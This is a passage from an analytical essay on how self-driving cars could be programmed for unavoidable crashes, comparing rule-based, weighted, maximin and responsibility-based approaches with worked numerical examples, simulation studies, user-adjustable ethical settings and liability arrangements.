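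Bracanović thinks that cars programmed to minimise deaths would cause the same kind of fear. A woman would die because she crossed a street where other people outnumbered her, and she would have lived if she had crossed the next street instead. A hospital would hardly ever have five patients and a matching donor at the same time, but nearly everyone uses the roads every day. If the software also considered age, health, occupation or criminal record, people would suspect the officials who controlled it of corruption or discrimination.

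He concedes that fewer people would die if the state made every car minimise deaths than if cars had no settings. He still prefers no settings, because he thinks the extra lives saved don't make up for the moral damage. He also expects cars without settings to kill fewer people than cars whose owners choose to protect themselves.

This argument is weakest on how much fear the cars would cause. People already live with fatal road accidents without being terrified, and cars that lowered everyone's risk might make them less afraid. Bracanović answers that one could defend killing the man in room 306 in the same way. He also says he aims to compare the cases, not to measure how people would feel. But a utilitarian needs that measurement to decide the matter. In the fleet example, fear and distrust would have to do more harm than 82 deaths per 1,000 alarms if the cars judged perfectly, or 41 if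 they misread one in five.

The comparison with room 306 also fits some road users better than others. The man was in no danger until the doctors chose him, and the same is true of the bystander on the pavement but not of the pedestrians in the road. The fear argument therefore supports the uninvolved-person rule more strongly than a ban on all comparisons.

A car without settings still has to do something when a crash is unavoidable. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes says that carmakers can fairly claim they are not programming trolley problems, but that the car will behave in some way whether or not anybody designed that behaviour. The simplest way to carry out Bracanović's proposal is to make the car always brake, which is also a rule whose results one can estimate.

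### How engineers write such rules

A planner can't use a list of rules until somebody ranks them. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects to Hare that everyday moral rules conflict far more often than he supposes, so people would constantly have to go back to critical thinking. Traffic rules conflict too, but the people who write them have often decided in advance which rule takes priority. In the Highway Code, as Collenette and colleagues note, a police officer's signals override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override the ordinary rules.

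The roboticist Andrea Censi and others turned this into a formal method called "rulebooks", which the self-driving company Motional has used. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, give an example that suits the method. The model traffic code for American states forbids stopping in a junction unless a driver has to stop to avoid conflict with other traffic. A programmer would rank avoiding the conflict above keeping the junction clear, and the planner would break the lower rule to obey the higher one.

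The order of the rules can determine who gets hurt. In the three-option example, if the top rule is never to steer at an uninvolved person and the next is to minimise harm to people already in danger, the car hits the wall. If the programmer inserts a rule between these two that forbids causing a second collision, the car brakes in its lane instead.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, is a set of rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The car keeps a calculated distance from the vehicles ahead and beside it, and responds in a set way if anyone comes closer. It must also try to avoid colliding with people who break the rules, as long as it doesn't come too close to somebody else.

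The safe following distance between two cars is simple to calculate. Suppose both are travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second. The one in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 25 metres. The one behind takes half a second to react, covering 10 metres, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, covering another 33. It therefore needs a gap of about 18 metres. If its programmers assumed it could brake as hard as the car in front, they would calculate a gap of only 10 metres.

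D'Amato and colleagues point out that RSS requires a considerably longer following distance than the law does, because it is meant to guarantee that the car never hits anyone. But a car that requires very large gaps may reject a swerve that would have been safe. RSS also doesn't specify what the car should do if a collision is unavoidable, or if avoiding one means breaking a traffic rule.

D'Amato and colleagues, including Gerdes and engineers from Ford, wrote their principles for those situations. The car owes a duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may break a traffic rule when necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if obeying would do more harm and nobody else is put at risk. Otherwise it obeys the traffic code, including speed limits that human drivers routinely ignore. Where the code calls for judgement,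 the car may do whatever keeps traffic moving without unreasonable risk, such as crossing the centre line to pass a double-parked van.

To turn this into software, they draw a boundary around the car at the smallest distance that satisfies its duty of care. The distance varies with speed, weather and the kind of road user. A second boundary, close to the car's body, marks a collision. When the planner predicts that someone will cross the inner boundary, it looks for a path in this order:

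1. Avoid the collision, keep the proper distance from everyone and obey the traffic code.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but keep the proper distance only from people other than the one who is the hazard.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking the code, without coming too close to anyone else, and return to lawful driving or a safe stop by the end of the path.
4. If no such path exists, brake and steer as hard as possible to soften the collision, still without coming too close to anyone else.

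In their example, a pedestrian steps into a two-lane road with a double yellow line down the middle. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line and goes round him. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane and brakes, even though it will hit him. In the three-option example, the car would brake in its lane, because swerving onto the pavement would endanger the bystander and hitting the wall would be a second collision.

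These principles are close to the empty-space rule, but their authors defend them on other grounds. They see traffic law as a social contract in which each person has rights, and they quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that "rights trump utility". They don't estimate how many people would die under their rules, and they acknowledge that the outcomes may not be the best possible. The planner treats every collision as equally bad, so it would stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian even if swerving carried only a slight risk of a scrape with the oncoming car.

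A rule-utilitarian could adopt the same principles because of the results they produce. Gerdes suggests some reasons in the Stanford HAI interview. People who followed the rules would know they had nothing to fear from the cars. The planner also wouldn't need to predict how badly each person would be hurt, which he considers practically impossible in the time available. Researchers could test both claims, since they are about consequences.

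### When breaking a traffic rule is safer

All of these systems depend on somebody deciding in advance when a car may break the law, and Reed and colleagues doubt that anyone can. They examined responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales on whether self-driving cars should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. The 178 respondents, who included carmakers, police forces, charities and private individuals, disagreed about both.

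Some said that a car should never speed, because any tolerance would become the new limit and a car that needed to speed to finish a manoeuvre should not have started it. Others wanted to allow speeding for five or ten seconds, to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrived or to slow down gently when entering an area with a lower limit. None would let a car speed just because its passenger asked.

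A majority would let a car mount the pavement to avoid a collision, but only as a last resort. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an ambulance or fire engine past, and about a third to keep traffic moving. Opponents mentioned burst tyres, lamp posts that might injure the passengers, and blind and elderly people who could not get out of the way.

D'Amato and colleagues would also let a car speed or leave the road to avoid an imminent collision, but not to make traffic smoother. In that case, they would have the maker ask regulators to change the rule. Reed and colleagues think no list of exceptions can cover every situation. They also think software can't learn the right exceptions from examples, because dangerous moments are rare and the recordings don't show why a driver was right to break a rule. They want governments to set an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores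 possible actions by what the public values. A car would then speed or mount the pavement whenever that scored best.

They say that their formula differs from classical utilitarianism because it can take into account who acts and how, as well as the outcome. But the car would still calculate case by case, which resembles the problem described in the collapse objection. The proposal would also lose much of the predictability they ask for elsewhere in the paper, because a pedestrian at the kerb can't work out the score.

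Their argument is more persuasive for speeding than for mounting the pavement. A car measures and records its own speed accurately, so a regulator can check afterwards whether it went over the limit for eight seconds to clear an oncoming lorry. Before mounting an occupied pavement, the car has to judge correctly whether the people in the road are real and what the people on the pavement will do next. In the fleet example, letting the car calculate in that situation saves lives only if it misreads fewer than 39 per cent of such alarms. A maker has no utilitarian case for the exception unless it can show from its own records that its cars' error rate is below that threshold.

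## Combining the rules and testing them in simulation

A programmer can mix the three rules. The simplest mixture gives passengers limited priority over other people. Other mixtures protect whoever faces the greatest risk, or shift risk towards whoever caused the danger. Researchers have built several of these mixtures into driving software and compared them in simulated traffic with versions that protect only the car.

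### Passenger weights between the extremes

With a passenger weight of w, the costs in the three-option example are:

braking in lane (A): 0.002w + 0.60

steering into the wall (B): 0.20w + 0.03

steering onto the pavement (C): 0.01w + 0.18

The car's choice depends on the weight and on whether the programmer has barred it from the pavement to protect the bystander:

| Passenger weight | Pavement allowed | Pavement barred |
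|---|---|---|
| Below 0.79 | Wall | Wall |
| 0.79 to 2.9 | Pavement | Wall |
| 2.9 to 52.5 | Pavement | Brake |
| Above 52.5 | Brake | Brake |

If the car is allowed to drive onto the pavement, weights of 2 and 50 give the same result. If it isn't, a weight of 3 is enough to make it brake, which adds 0.57 expected deaths among the pedestrians to avoid 0.198 among the passengers. The threshold for braking falls from 5.8 with one passenger to 1.4 with four.

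Equal treatment is close to the point at which the car's decision changes. A programmer who thought passengers should count for slightly less than other people, because they brought the car, might set the weight at 0.75, and the car would then hit the wall.

In ordinary driving there are no such jumps, and every change in the weight moves the car a little. Suppose a car with one passenger has two metres of free space to divide between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Each person's risk is inversely proportional to the gap on their side, and at equal gaps the cyclist's risk is 16 times the passenger's (invented figures). The cost is lowest when:

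gap to the lorry ÷ gap to the cyclist = √(w ÷ 16)

With a weight of 1, the car leaves the cyclist 160 cm and the lorry 40 cm. The cyclist gets 133 cm with a weight of 4 and only 57 cm with a weight of 100. The weight can therefore affect every cyclist the car passes, even if it makes no difference in most emergencies.

### Protecting whoever is worst off

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of a just society without knowing their own position in it. He argued that they would choose the arrangement in which the worst-off person fares best, a principle known as maximin. In 2017 Derek Leben applied maximin to self-driving car crashes. His software would estimate each person's chance of survival under each option, then choose the option whose lowest chance is highest.

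In the three-option example, the car hits the wall under Leben's rule, because the lowest chance of survival is then 90 per cent, compared with 85 per cent if it steers onto the pavement and 80 per cent if it brakes.

Gogoll and Müller reached a different answer from a similar starting point because they let people assume an equal chance of being in each position. People who assume this would choose the pavement. They would choose the wall only if they were willing to accept a slightly higher overall risk to keep the risk in every position at 10 per cent or less. Rawls thought such caution reasonable partly because people choosing the basic institutions of a society could not estimate the probabilities. That reason is weaker here because a planner has estimates, however poor.

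Keeling objected that Leben's rule gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person. If the car in the example were a minibus with 20 passengers, hitting the wall would cause 2.03 expected deaths and steering onto the pavement would cause 0.28, but the rule would still choose the wall because the highest individual risks wouldn't change. The rule would also expose a hundred people to a 20 per cent risk each to spare one person a 21 per cent risk. A programmer who wants to give the worst-off person some priority, but less than Leben's rule does, can include that person's position as one term in a longer formula.

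### Giving more of the risk to whoever caused the danger

None of these calculations takes into account why the pedestrians are in the road. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that people who are responsible for a danger should bear more of the risk. In his main example, three students racing each other home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can't stop in time and can miss them only by steering at a man walking back to work after lunch. Kauppinen thinks she must not do that because, although the students don't deserve to die, the man had no part in their race and should not bear the risk they created.

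Kauppinen then changes one fact, so that three marathon runners follow a misleading sign off the closed course, jump a barrier and land in front of a car. Because they had good reason to believe there was no traffic, he thinks they are as innocent as the man on his way back from lunch, and that the driver should therefore steer towards him to save the three.

On his account, people are responsible for a dangerous situation if they could have known that their action might create it, had a reasonable alternative, and acted voluntarily. Someone who runs into the road to escape a terrorist doesn't meet the second condition.

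Passengers usually meet all three, because anyone who goes for a drive knows that cars sometimes endanger people. Kauppinen imagines a well-maintained self-driving car that goes out of control and must either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or fall into a ravine with its user. He thinks the programmer should choose the ravine. A human driver might be entitled to refuse to sacrifice herself, but the programmer is a third party whose own life is not at stake.

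Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that the user of a car that crashes did the same as every other user and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes the blame, but the user still chose an activity that could foreseeably put somebody in danger. Because the user's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen would have the sunbather share some of the risk if that were possible.

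Under his principle, the car in the three-option example would brake if the pedestrians were careless. If a misleading sign had sent them into the road, only the passengers would have any responsibility, and the car would have to hit the wall. Its cameras would show the same thing in both cases. Kauppinen accepts that present and near-future software can't make this judgement. He sees this as a reason to restrict self-driving cars where they meet many people, to be weighed against the accidents they prevent. He expects human drivers to do better, but the two drivers he describes work out what is happening from people's clothes and the time of year, which would be hard to do with half a second to react.

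The passenger part of his proposal is easier to program, since the car always has data on who is inside it. It amounts to giving passengers a weight below 1.

Geisslinger and colleagues put responsibility into their planner as a discount. If somebody is responsible for the danger, the planner reduces the weight of their risk by a share r, which must stay below 1 so that nobody's safety counts for nothing. It looks for responsibility in three places:

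- Whether the person is somewhere they could not have reached without breaking a traffic rule.
- How heavy their vehicle is, since heavy vehicles bring more danger onto the road.
- Who had room to avoid the collision. A driver who runs into the car in front usually did.

The first test would treat the students and the marathon runners alike. In the three-option example, the car would brake instead of steering onto the pavement only if it discounted the pedestrians' risk by more than 72 per cent. It would drive into the wall if it discounted the passengers' risk by just over 21 per cent on account of the car's mass. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the discounts to later research.

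### Claims and categories

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes ethical valence theory, which separates the severity of a person's likely injury from the priority society gives that kind of person. Everyone near the car has a claim not to be harmed, and a worse injury would make the claim stronger. Everyone also has a "valence", a rank based on a category such as pedestrian, cyclist or passenger. A "moral profile" determines how the car weighs claims and valences.

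The method applies only when every available action would endanger a passenger, endanger someone else or break a traffic rule; otherwise, ordinary software drives the car. To estimate how bad an injury would be, the method uses the change in speed at which about one person in ten is seriously injured. Evans and colleagues take this to be 25 km/h for a pedestrian. For people in cars, it is 28 km/h in a frontal crash, 38 km/h when hit from behind, and 20 or 23 km/h when hit from the side, depending on which side.

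They describe two example profiles. The "risk-averse altruist" protects the person with the highest valence unless the risk to the passengers is severe. The "threshold egoist" protects the passengers unless the risk to anyone with a higher valence is severe.

Taken literally, these profiles can do the opposite of what their names suggest. Suppose pedestrians rank above passengers and a 10 per cent risk of death counts as severe. In the three-option example, the altruist profile forbids hitting the wall, because that would put the passengers at severe risk. The egoist profile forbids braking in lane or steering onto the pavement, because either would put a pedestrian at severe risk, so the car hits the wall. A buyer who chose "egoist" for protection would get the option most dangerous to passengers. Anyone comparing such profiles therefore needs to know their thresholds as well as their names.

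Evans and colleagues do not let the car add up claims, so three people with moderate claims don't outweigh one person with a strong claim. This avoids sacrificing one person for many small benefits to others, but it exposes the method to Keeling's minibus problem.

The valences are the most disputed part. They could in principle reflect age, health or occupation, and Evans and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out what a society would accept. But they note that the German ethics commission forbids distinctions based on personal features, which would leave little to base valences on besides the type of road user. They also admit that the injury estimates their method depends on are approximate, because the car has no data on how people are sitting or how strong another vehicle is.

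### Adding principles together

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner combines several principles into one risk score. Apart from the discount for responsibility, the score has three terms: the average risk to everyone the car has detected; the average difference in risk between all pairs of people, which penalises unequal sharing; and the worst harm anyone could suffer.

The table applies a simplified version to the three-option example, using the highest individual risk for the last term, as Leben does. The actual planner leaves out the probability of the worst harm and partly compensates by raising the harm value to a power, which reduces moderate harms more than extreme ones.

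| Option | Average risk | Average difference between two people | Highest risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | 10.0 | 12.0 | 20 | 42.0 |
| B. Wall | 3.8 | 5.1 | 10 | 19.0 |
| C. Pavement | 3.2 | 4.9 | 15 | 23.1 |

(Risks are in per cent and differences in percentage points.)

The car hits the wall, although two of the three terms favour the pavement. All the terms have the same weight, but this doesn't give the principles equal influence. The options differ most in their highest risk, so that term determines the choice. The car would choose the pavement only if the programmer cut that term's weight to about a sixth of the others'.

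The equality term can also lead the planner to raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose that a cyclist faces a 10 per cent risk and a passenger faces none. With equal weights, the average of 5 and the difference of 10 add up to 15. If the car raised the passenger's risk to 10 per cent without helping the cyclist, the average would be 10 and the difference zero, so the total would fall to 10 and the planner would choose this option. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention a published criticism that some of the planner's principles can conflict, as they do here.

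The planner also has a limit on acceptable risk. For example, it stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. It may choose a path above the limit only if every path exceeds it, and it then chooses based on risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress.

To test the planner, Geisslinger and colleagues ran it through 2,000 simulated scenes from American, European and Chinese roads. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were handmade to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally and compared the planner with a selfish one, which counted only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. In most scenes the risks were close to zero under all three planners, so they compared the 100 highest risk values.

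The ethical and selfish planners, which both took risk into account, were safer for everyone than the standard one. They put the car at similar risk, but the ethical planner put other road users at much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as a shift of risk onto the car that helped pedestrians and cyclists more than it hurt the passengers. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the most risk, because collisions injure them more.

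The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to people outside the car was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attributed to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The other vehicles and pedestrians followed fixed paths, so the researchers could not test the discount for responsibility. They also applied several principles at once, so they could not tell which ones helped.

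### Cars that learn to count other people's risk

Li and Okhrin trained cars by reinforcement learning, and the "ethical" version used the same three terms. They trained the cars in about 1,300 recorded American traffic scenes and tested them in 75 scenes not used in training. In the table, a lower cost limit means training allowed less danger.

| Version | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
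|---|---|---|---|
| No separate risk score | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

These figures are useful only for comparison. A real car that gave other people a 7 per cent risk of serious injury in one short scene would quickly be taken off the road.

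The largest difference is between the car with no separate risk score and all the others. Even the selfish car put other people at less than half as much risk, because a car that avoids being hit also avoids hitting people. In one scene with a cyclist on a two-way road and dense oncoming traffic, the car without a risk score tried to squeeze past the cyclist, while the ethical car stayed behind.

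Li and Okhrin conclude that giving weight to the risk to others also makes the car itself safer. Their figures support this at the two stricter limits, but at a limit of 1.0 the selfish car faced less risk. The results also varied so much between scenes that the spread was often as large as the average. At the strictest limit, for example, the ethical car's risk to others averaged 0.071, give or take 0.074.

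The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the selfish car. The ethical cost adds up three kinds of danger and the selfish cost includes only one, so the same limit probably forces the ethical car to drive more cautiously in general. Some of its advantage may come from this extra caution rather than from counting the danger to other people.

The training method can also matter more than the rule. When Li and Okhrin tried a simpler network with no memory of earlier moments, its ethical version put other people at more risk than its selfish version at all three limits (0.213 against 0.158 at the strictest). A maker that writes a fair cost function still has to check that the trained car follows it.

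### Changing only the risk score

Tolksdorf and colleagues avoided some of these problems by keeping one planner and changing only whose risk it counted. They ran each scene once with the egoistic score and three times each with the altruistic and collective scores, assuming in turn that other drivers could predict the car's movements well, moderately or badly. About four-fifths of the scenes were variations on a T-junction, and the rest were merges and motorway driving.

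Counting everyone's risk made the car slightly less safe and other people safer, and it slowed the car very little. In the T-junction scenes, the egoistic car covered an average of 52.3 metres and the collective car between 51.7 and 52.0. In the merging scenes, the collective car travelled farther than the egoistic one when the researchers assumed that other drivers could predict it well.

The altruistic car ignored its own safety, yet it did not consistently make other people much safer than the collective car did. At the T-junctions it travelled less far and came closer to other vehicles, with an average gap of 3.6 to 4.0 metres, compared with 4.1 metres for the egoistic car. Most collisions injure people on both sides, so a planner that ignores the risk to one side discards information that could help it avoid collisions.

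This is better evidence of the effect of changing the rule than the reinforcement-learning study, because nothing else changed. It suggests that protecting others increases the risk to passengers, but not by much. It doesn't show that the change saves lives overall, since a small percentage increase in a large risk can outweigh a large percentage decrease in a small one.

### Five theories and three manoeuvres

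*Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021) presents a program meant to let users choose among five settings named after ethical theories. Each setting ranks eight concerns, such as harming as few people as possible, protecting passengers and protecting people outside. The simulated car travels at 50 km/h and can turn left, turn right or carry on when it is too late to brake.

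| Scene | Utilitarian and egoist | Distributive justice, Kantian and altruist |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian ahead, left lane empty | Turn left, no crash | Turn left, no crash |
| One pedestrian ahead, another to the right, oncoming lorry to the left | Carry on, hit one pedestrian | Turn left, hit the lorry |
| One passenger, two pedestrians ahead, parked car to the right | Turn right, hit the parked car | Turn right, hit the parked car |
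| Two passengers, one pedestrian ahead, parked car to the right | Carry on, hit the pedestrian | Turn right, hit the parked car |

The last row shows how much a theory's results depend on the way a programmer encodes it. The program assumes that any pedestrian the car hits will die, and its figures rate a crash with a parked car as one of the least deadly kinds. Yet the utilitarian setting kills the pedestrian to spare two passengers that crash. It first compares the number of passengers with the number of people outside and protects the larger group, regardless of how badly either would be hurt.

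A car that minimised expected deaths would almost certainly turn. If hitting the parked car gave each passenger a 1 per cent risk of death (an invented figure), turning would cause 0.02 expected deaths and carrying on would cause 1.

The egoist setting also does not always put passengers first. Millan Blanquel assumes that the law would not allow a car to harm two people to save one, so the program switches the setting off whenever the people outside the car outnumber the passengers. That is why the egoist car hits the parked car in the third scene.

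Millan Blanquel concludes that the settings behave as intended. The scenes show that the program follows its rankings, but they can't establish whether those rankings represent the theories. The simulation also did not include uncertainty in what the car detects, and adding it might change the results.

### Teaching the rule through human ratings

A programmer can ask people to judge how a car behaves and train it to do what they prefer, instead of writing a rule. *The Ethical Decision Head* tested this with 200 invented emergencies in which the car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The utilitarian choice, the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians, was to stay on course in 60 cases, swerve left in 100 and swerve right in 40.

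Two college students with no training in ethics looked at pairs of simulated actions and picked the more ethically appropriate one. A network then learned to give each action a score that predicted their choices:

chance that a rater prefers action 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of action 2 − score of action 1))

If action 1 scores one point more than action 2, for example, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer it 73 per cent of the time. The car learned by trial and error, using a reward that was 70 per cent this score and 30 per cent fixed safety rules.

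The resulting car gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5 per cent of the 40 cases set aside for testing. In about half the cases, it sacrificed itself instead of minimising casualties. When the researchers removed the ratings and rewarded the utilitarian result directly, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

They conclude that the car faithfully learned the raters' values, and that those values were not utilitarian. People often judge harm from action more harshly than harm from inaction, and the raters also seem to have admired self-sacrifice.

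The results could also mean that the training failed. The car never swerved left, though that was the right answer in half the cases. A general dislike of swerving doesn't explain this, because the car swerved right quite often. A program that always swerved left would have scored 50 per cent over the full set of cases, which is higher than the trained car's test score. The researchers' graphs show the score predicted from the ratings levelling off while the true utilitarian result kept getting worse, which they describe as overfitting to noise in the ratings. There were only two raters, so it is impossible to tell whether their ratings reflect a shared moral view or individual quirks.

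The gap between the two accuracy figures is also uncertain. Accuracy on a test of 40 cases must be a multiple of 2.5 per cent, so the 90.3 per cent figure must come from another measurement, probably one taken during training.

The study still gives a good reason not to use open-ended ratings to teach a specific rule. The researchers asked the raters what was ethical, then judged the car by whether it saved the most people. A maker that wants a utilitarian car should reward fewer expected deaths directly, or tell the raters to apply that standard and check that they do. A maker that wants the car to reflect public opinion needs far more than two raters. It also has to test the trained car on cases where the possible rules require different actions, since a car could get good average ratings even if it never swerves left.

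### What simulation cannot show

Dangerous scenes are more common in simulations than on real roads because researchers choose or invent them. Ordinary driving would produce almost no crashes to study. Suppose that one rule prevents 0.4 deaths in each emergency like the three-option example, but adds one expected death per million ordinary junctions. It saves lives overall only if there is more than one such emergency for every 400,000 junctions, and none of these studies measured how often such emergencies occur.

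The people in the simulations don't learn, and in the tests by Geisslinger and colleagues and by Tolksdorf and colleagues, they didn't brake. A real driver might slow down when a car following the selfish rule turned across her path, which would make the rule look safer, or she might not expect the turn and crash. Over months, pedestrians might learn which cars always yield. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that discounting the risk to people who break traffic rules would discourage pedestrians from stepping out on purpose, but testing this would require people who know about the discount and can change their habits.

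A simulation also cannot show that its injury estimates are right. Geisslinger and colleagues used one formula both to choose the car's path and to measure the resulting harm, and Li and Okhrin borrowed it for both purposes. If the formula is wrong, the same error affects both the choice of path and the measured harm, so the test cannot reveal it.

Such a mistake can reverse the choice. At about 50 km/h, a pedestrian's risk of death on the newer American curve is 40 per cent of the risk on the older one. If everyone outside the car in the three-option example faced only 40 per cent of the estimated risk, the passenger weight above which the car brakes instead of hitting the wall would fall from 2.9 to 1.2. A car with a passenger weight of 2 would then hit the wall if it used the older curve and brake if it used the newer one. Either choice would pass a simulation that measured harm with the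 planner's own curve.

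## Deciding who sets the rule

A car's user, its maker or the state could decide how much weight the car's software gives to passengers. Cars have a personal setting if each user chooses the weight, and a mandatory setting if the state fixes one rule for all cars.

### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose giving the user a dial with three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In impartial mode, it minimises deaths and counts everyone equally. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. The user could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when a child is on board. A version of egoistic mode could also protect the user's relatives outside the car.

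The knob's setting matters only when a passenger's life is at stake. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, and its passengers are safe in both cases, Contissa and colleagues would have it kill as few people as possible.

"The Ethical Knob" also describes a knob with a continuous range of settings, because real crashes involve probabilities. At position x, a passenger's life has a weight of x and anyone else's has a weight of 1 − x, so at 0.6 a passenger's life has 1.5 times the weight of anyone else's. Suppose swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 per cent, the weighted risk of staying on course would fall to 0.28 and the car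 would stay on course, although an impartial car would still swerve.

Users would find this scale hard to judge. The passenger weight is x ÷ (1 − x), which is 1 in the middle of the dial, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. In the three-option example, the car drives onto the pavement at every position from 0.44 to 0.98. If the programmer has barred the pavement, the car hits the wall at 0.7 and brakes at 0.8. Users could not tell from the dial that turning it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.57 expected deaths among the pedestrians.

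The philosopher Jason Millar supports personal settings because he thinks a car acts as its user's moral proxy. Nyholm adds that people who choose a setting may be easier to hold responsible for the results. Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, opposes adjustable settings, partly because some people might choose them for racist reasons. That would be possible only if the settings did more than weigh passengers against everyone else. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, expect that people who could program their cars freely would favour their own families or people like themselves.

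### Making users pay for their settings

A driver who kills a pedestrian to save her own life may be able to plead necessity. The details vary by country, but the danger must generally be present, unavoidable and not of her own making, and the harm she does must be proportionate to it. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this defence would protect a programmer, who is in no danger, and they think no legal system would excuse programming a car to kill several people to save one. A knob gives the choice back to somebody whose life is at stake, so they suggest that the defence may apply again.

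This is doubtful, because a user who sets the knob before leaving home isn't in danger either. Contissa and colleagues themselves argue that choosing in advance removes the distinction between swerving and failing to swerve. It also removes the panic that leads people to forgive a frightened driver.

They are unsure about extreme settings. If a user values her own life at 99 times anyone else's, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose her to a 2 per cent risk of death (her weighted risk is 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.02, and the pedestrian's is 0.01 × 1, or 0.01). They would let regulators or courts decide how much selfishness to allow, and would hold the manufacturer liable too if its knob offered an illegal setting.

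Even if necessity kept the user out of prison, she might still owe compensation, and Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings. Suppose, for illustration, that one car in 100,000 meets the three-option emergency each year, and that each death outside the car costs the insurer $5 million. In that emergency, a setting that makes the car brake instead of steering onto the pavement adds 0.42 expected deaths outside the car, so it should add $21 a year to the premium. It also prevents 0.008 expected deaths inside, which is worth 40 cents a year at $5 million per life. The setting would be worth buying only for a user who valued her passengers' lives at more than 52.5 times that amount.

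Insurers could therefore discourage selfish settings without a ban, as long as the premium depended on the setting. But $21 is not much money, and some people would pay it. Pedestrians would still face the higher risk, and compensation would not help those who were killed.

A flat premium would work badly if users could choose their car's setting with a knob. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose that all users share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage. They think this is fair because every user takes a similar risk with other people's lives. With a knob, the risks would differ, and users who chose the impartial setting would help pay for the victims of those who didn't.

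### Leaving it to the maker

If makers set the rule, Contissa and colleagues expect the market to push them towards protecting passengers, since passengers buy or rent the cars and pedestrians don't. The outcry over the Mercedes-Benz statement shows that the public can push back, but only when it knows the rule. Makers could agree on a common standard, but if buyers wanted more protection, each maker would gain by quietly giving its passengers' safety more weight, and outsiders would struggle to detect the change.

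### The prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal settings would leave everyone less safe, including people who care only about themselves. They think users would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone cooperated.

In *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their argument, Pan (2022) gives an example in which one car carries two people and another carries one, and each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats. The people in one of the cars will die. If both cars minimise harm, the car with one person gives way and one person dies. If both are selfish, which car's occupants die is left to chance, and on average 1.5 people die.

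The table gives one person's risk of death. The two cases in which the settings differ assume that a harm-minimising car gives way only if it carries fewer people, and that if neither car gives way, chance decides the outcome.

| | Others minimise harm | Others are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **You minimise harm** | 33% | 67% |
| **You are selfish** | 17% | 50% |

The argument then has five steps:

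1. If others minimise harm, switching to the selfish setting cuts your risk from 33 to 17 per cent.
2. If others are selfish, switching cuts it from 67 to 50 per cent.
3. Anyone who wants to be as safe as possible therefore chooses the selfish setting. People who would minimise harm if others did the same find that they are being exploited, and they switch too.
4. Everyone ends up with a 50 per cent risk, although 33 per cent was available.
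5. Nobody can correct this alone, so the state should require all cars to minimise harm. Gogoll and Müller suggest an industry standard that binds the makers directly.

Savulescu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They compare the problem to cutting carbon emissions and say that the market should not decide.

The third step assumes that people care mostly about their own safety. In a representative German survey, Krügel found that people were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This suggests that the conflict may be milder when the choice is between risks rather than certain deaths. A user who doesn't mind being exploited also has no reason to switch.

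### Drivers who never walk

In Pan's example, everyone is in a car. The argument changes when one side is on foot, because a person's own setting then protects her only when she is a passenger, and other people's settings affect her only when she is a pedestrian.

Suppose the cars in the three-option example may not use the pavement. A car that minimises deaths then hits the wall, and a passenger-first car brakes. A person's average risk in such emergencies depends on how often she is one of the pedestrians:

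| How often she is a pedestrian | All cars minimise deaths | All cars put passengers first |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20% of the time | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| 50% of the time | 5.5% | 10.1% |
| Always | 1% | 20% |

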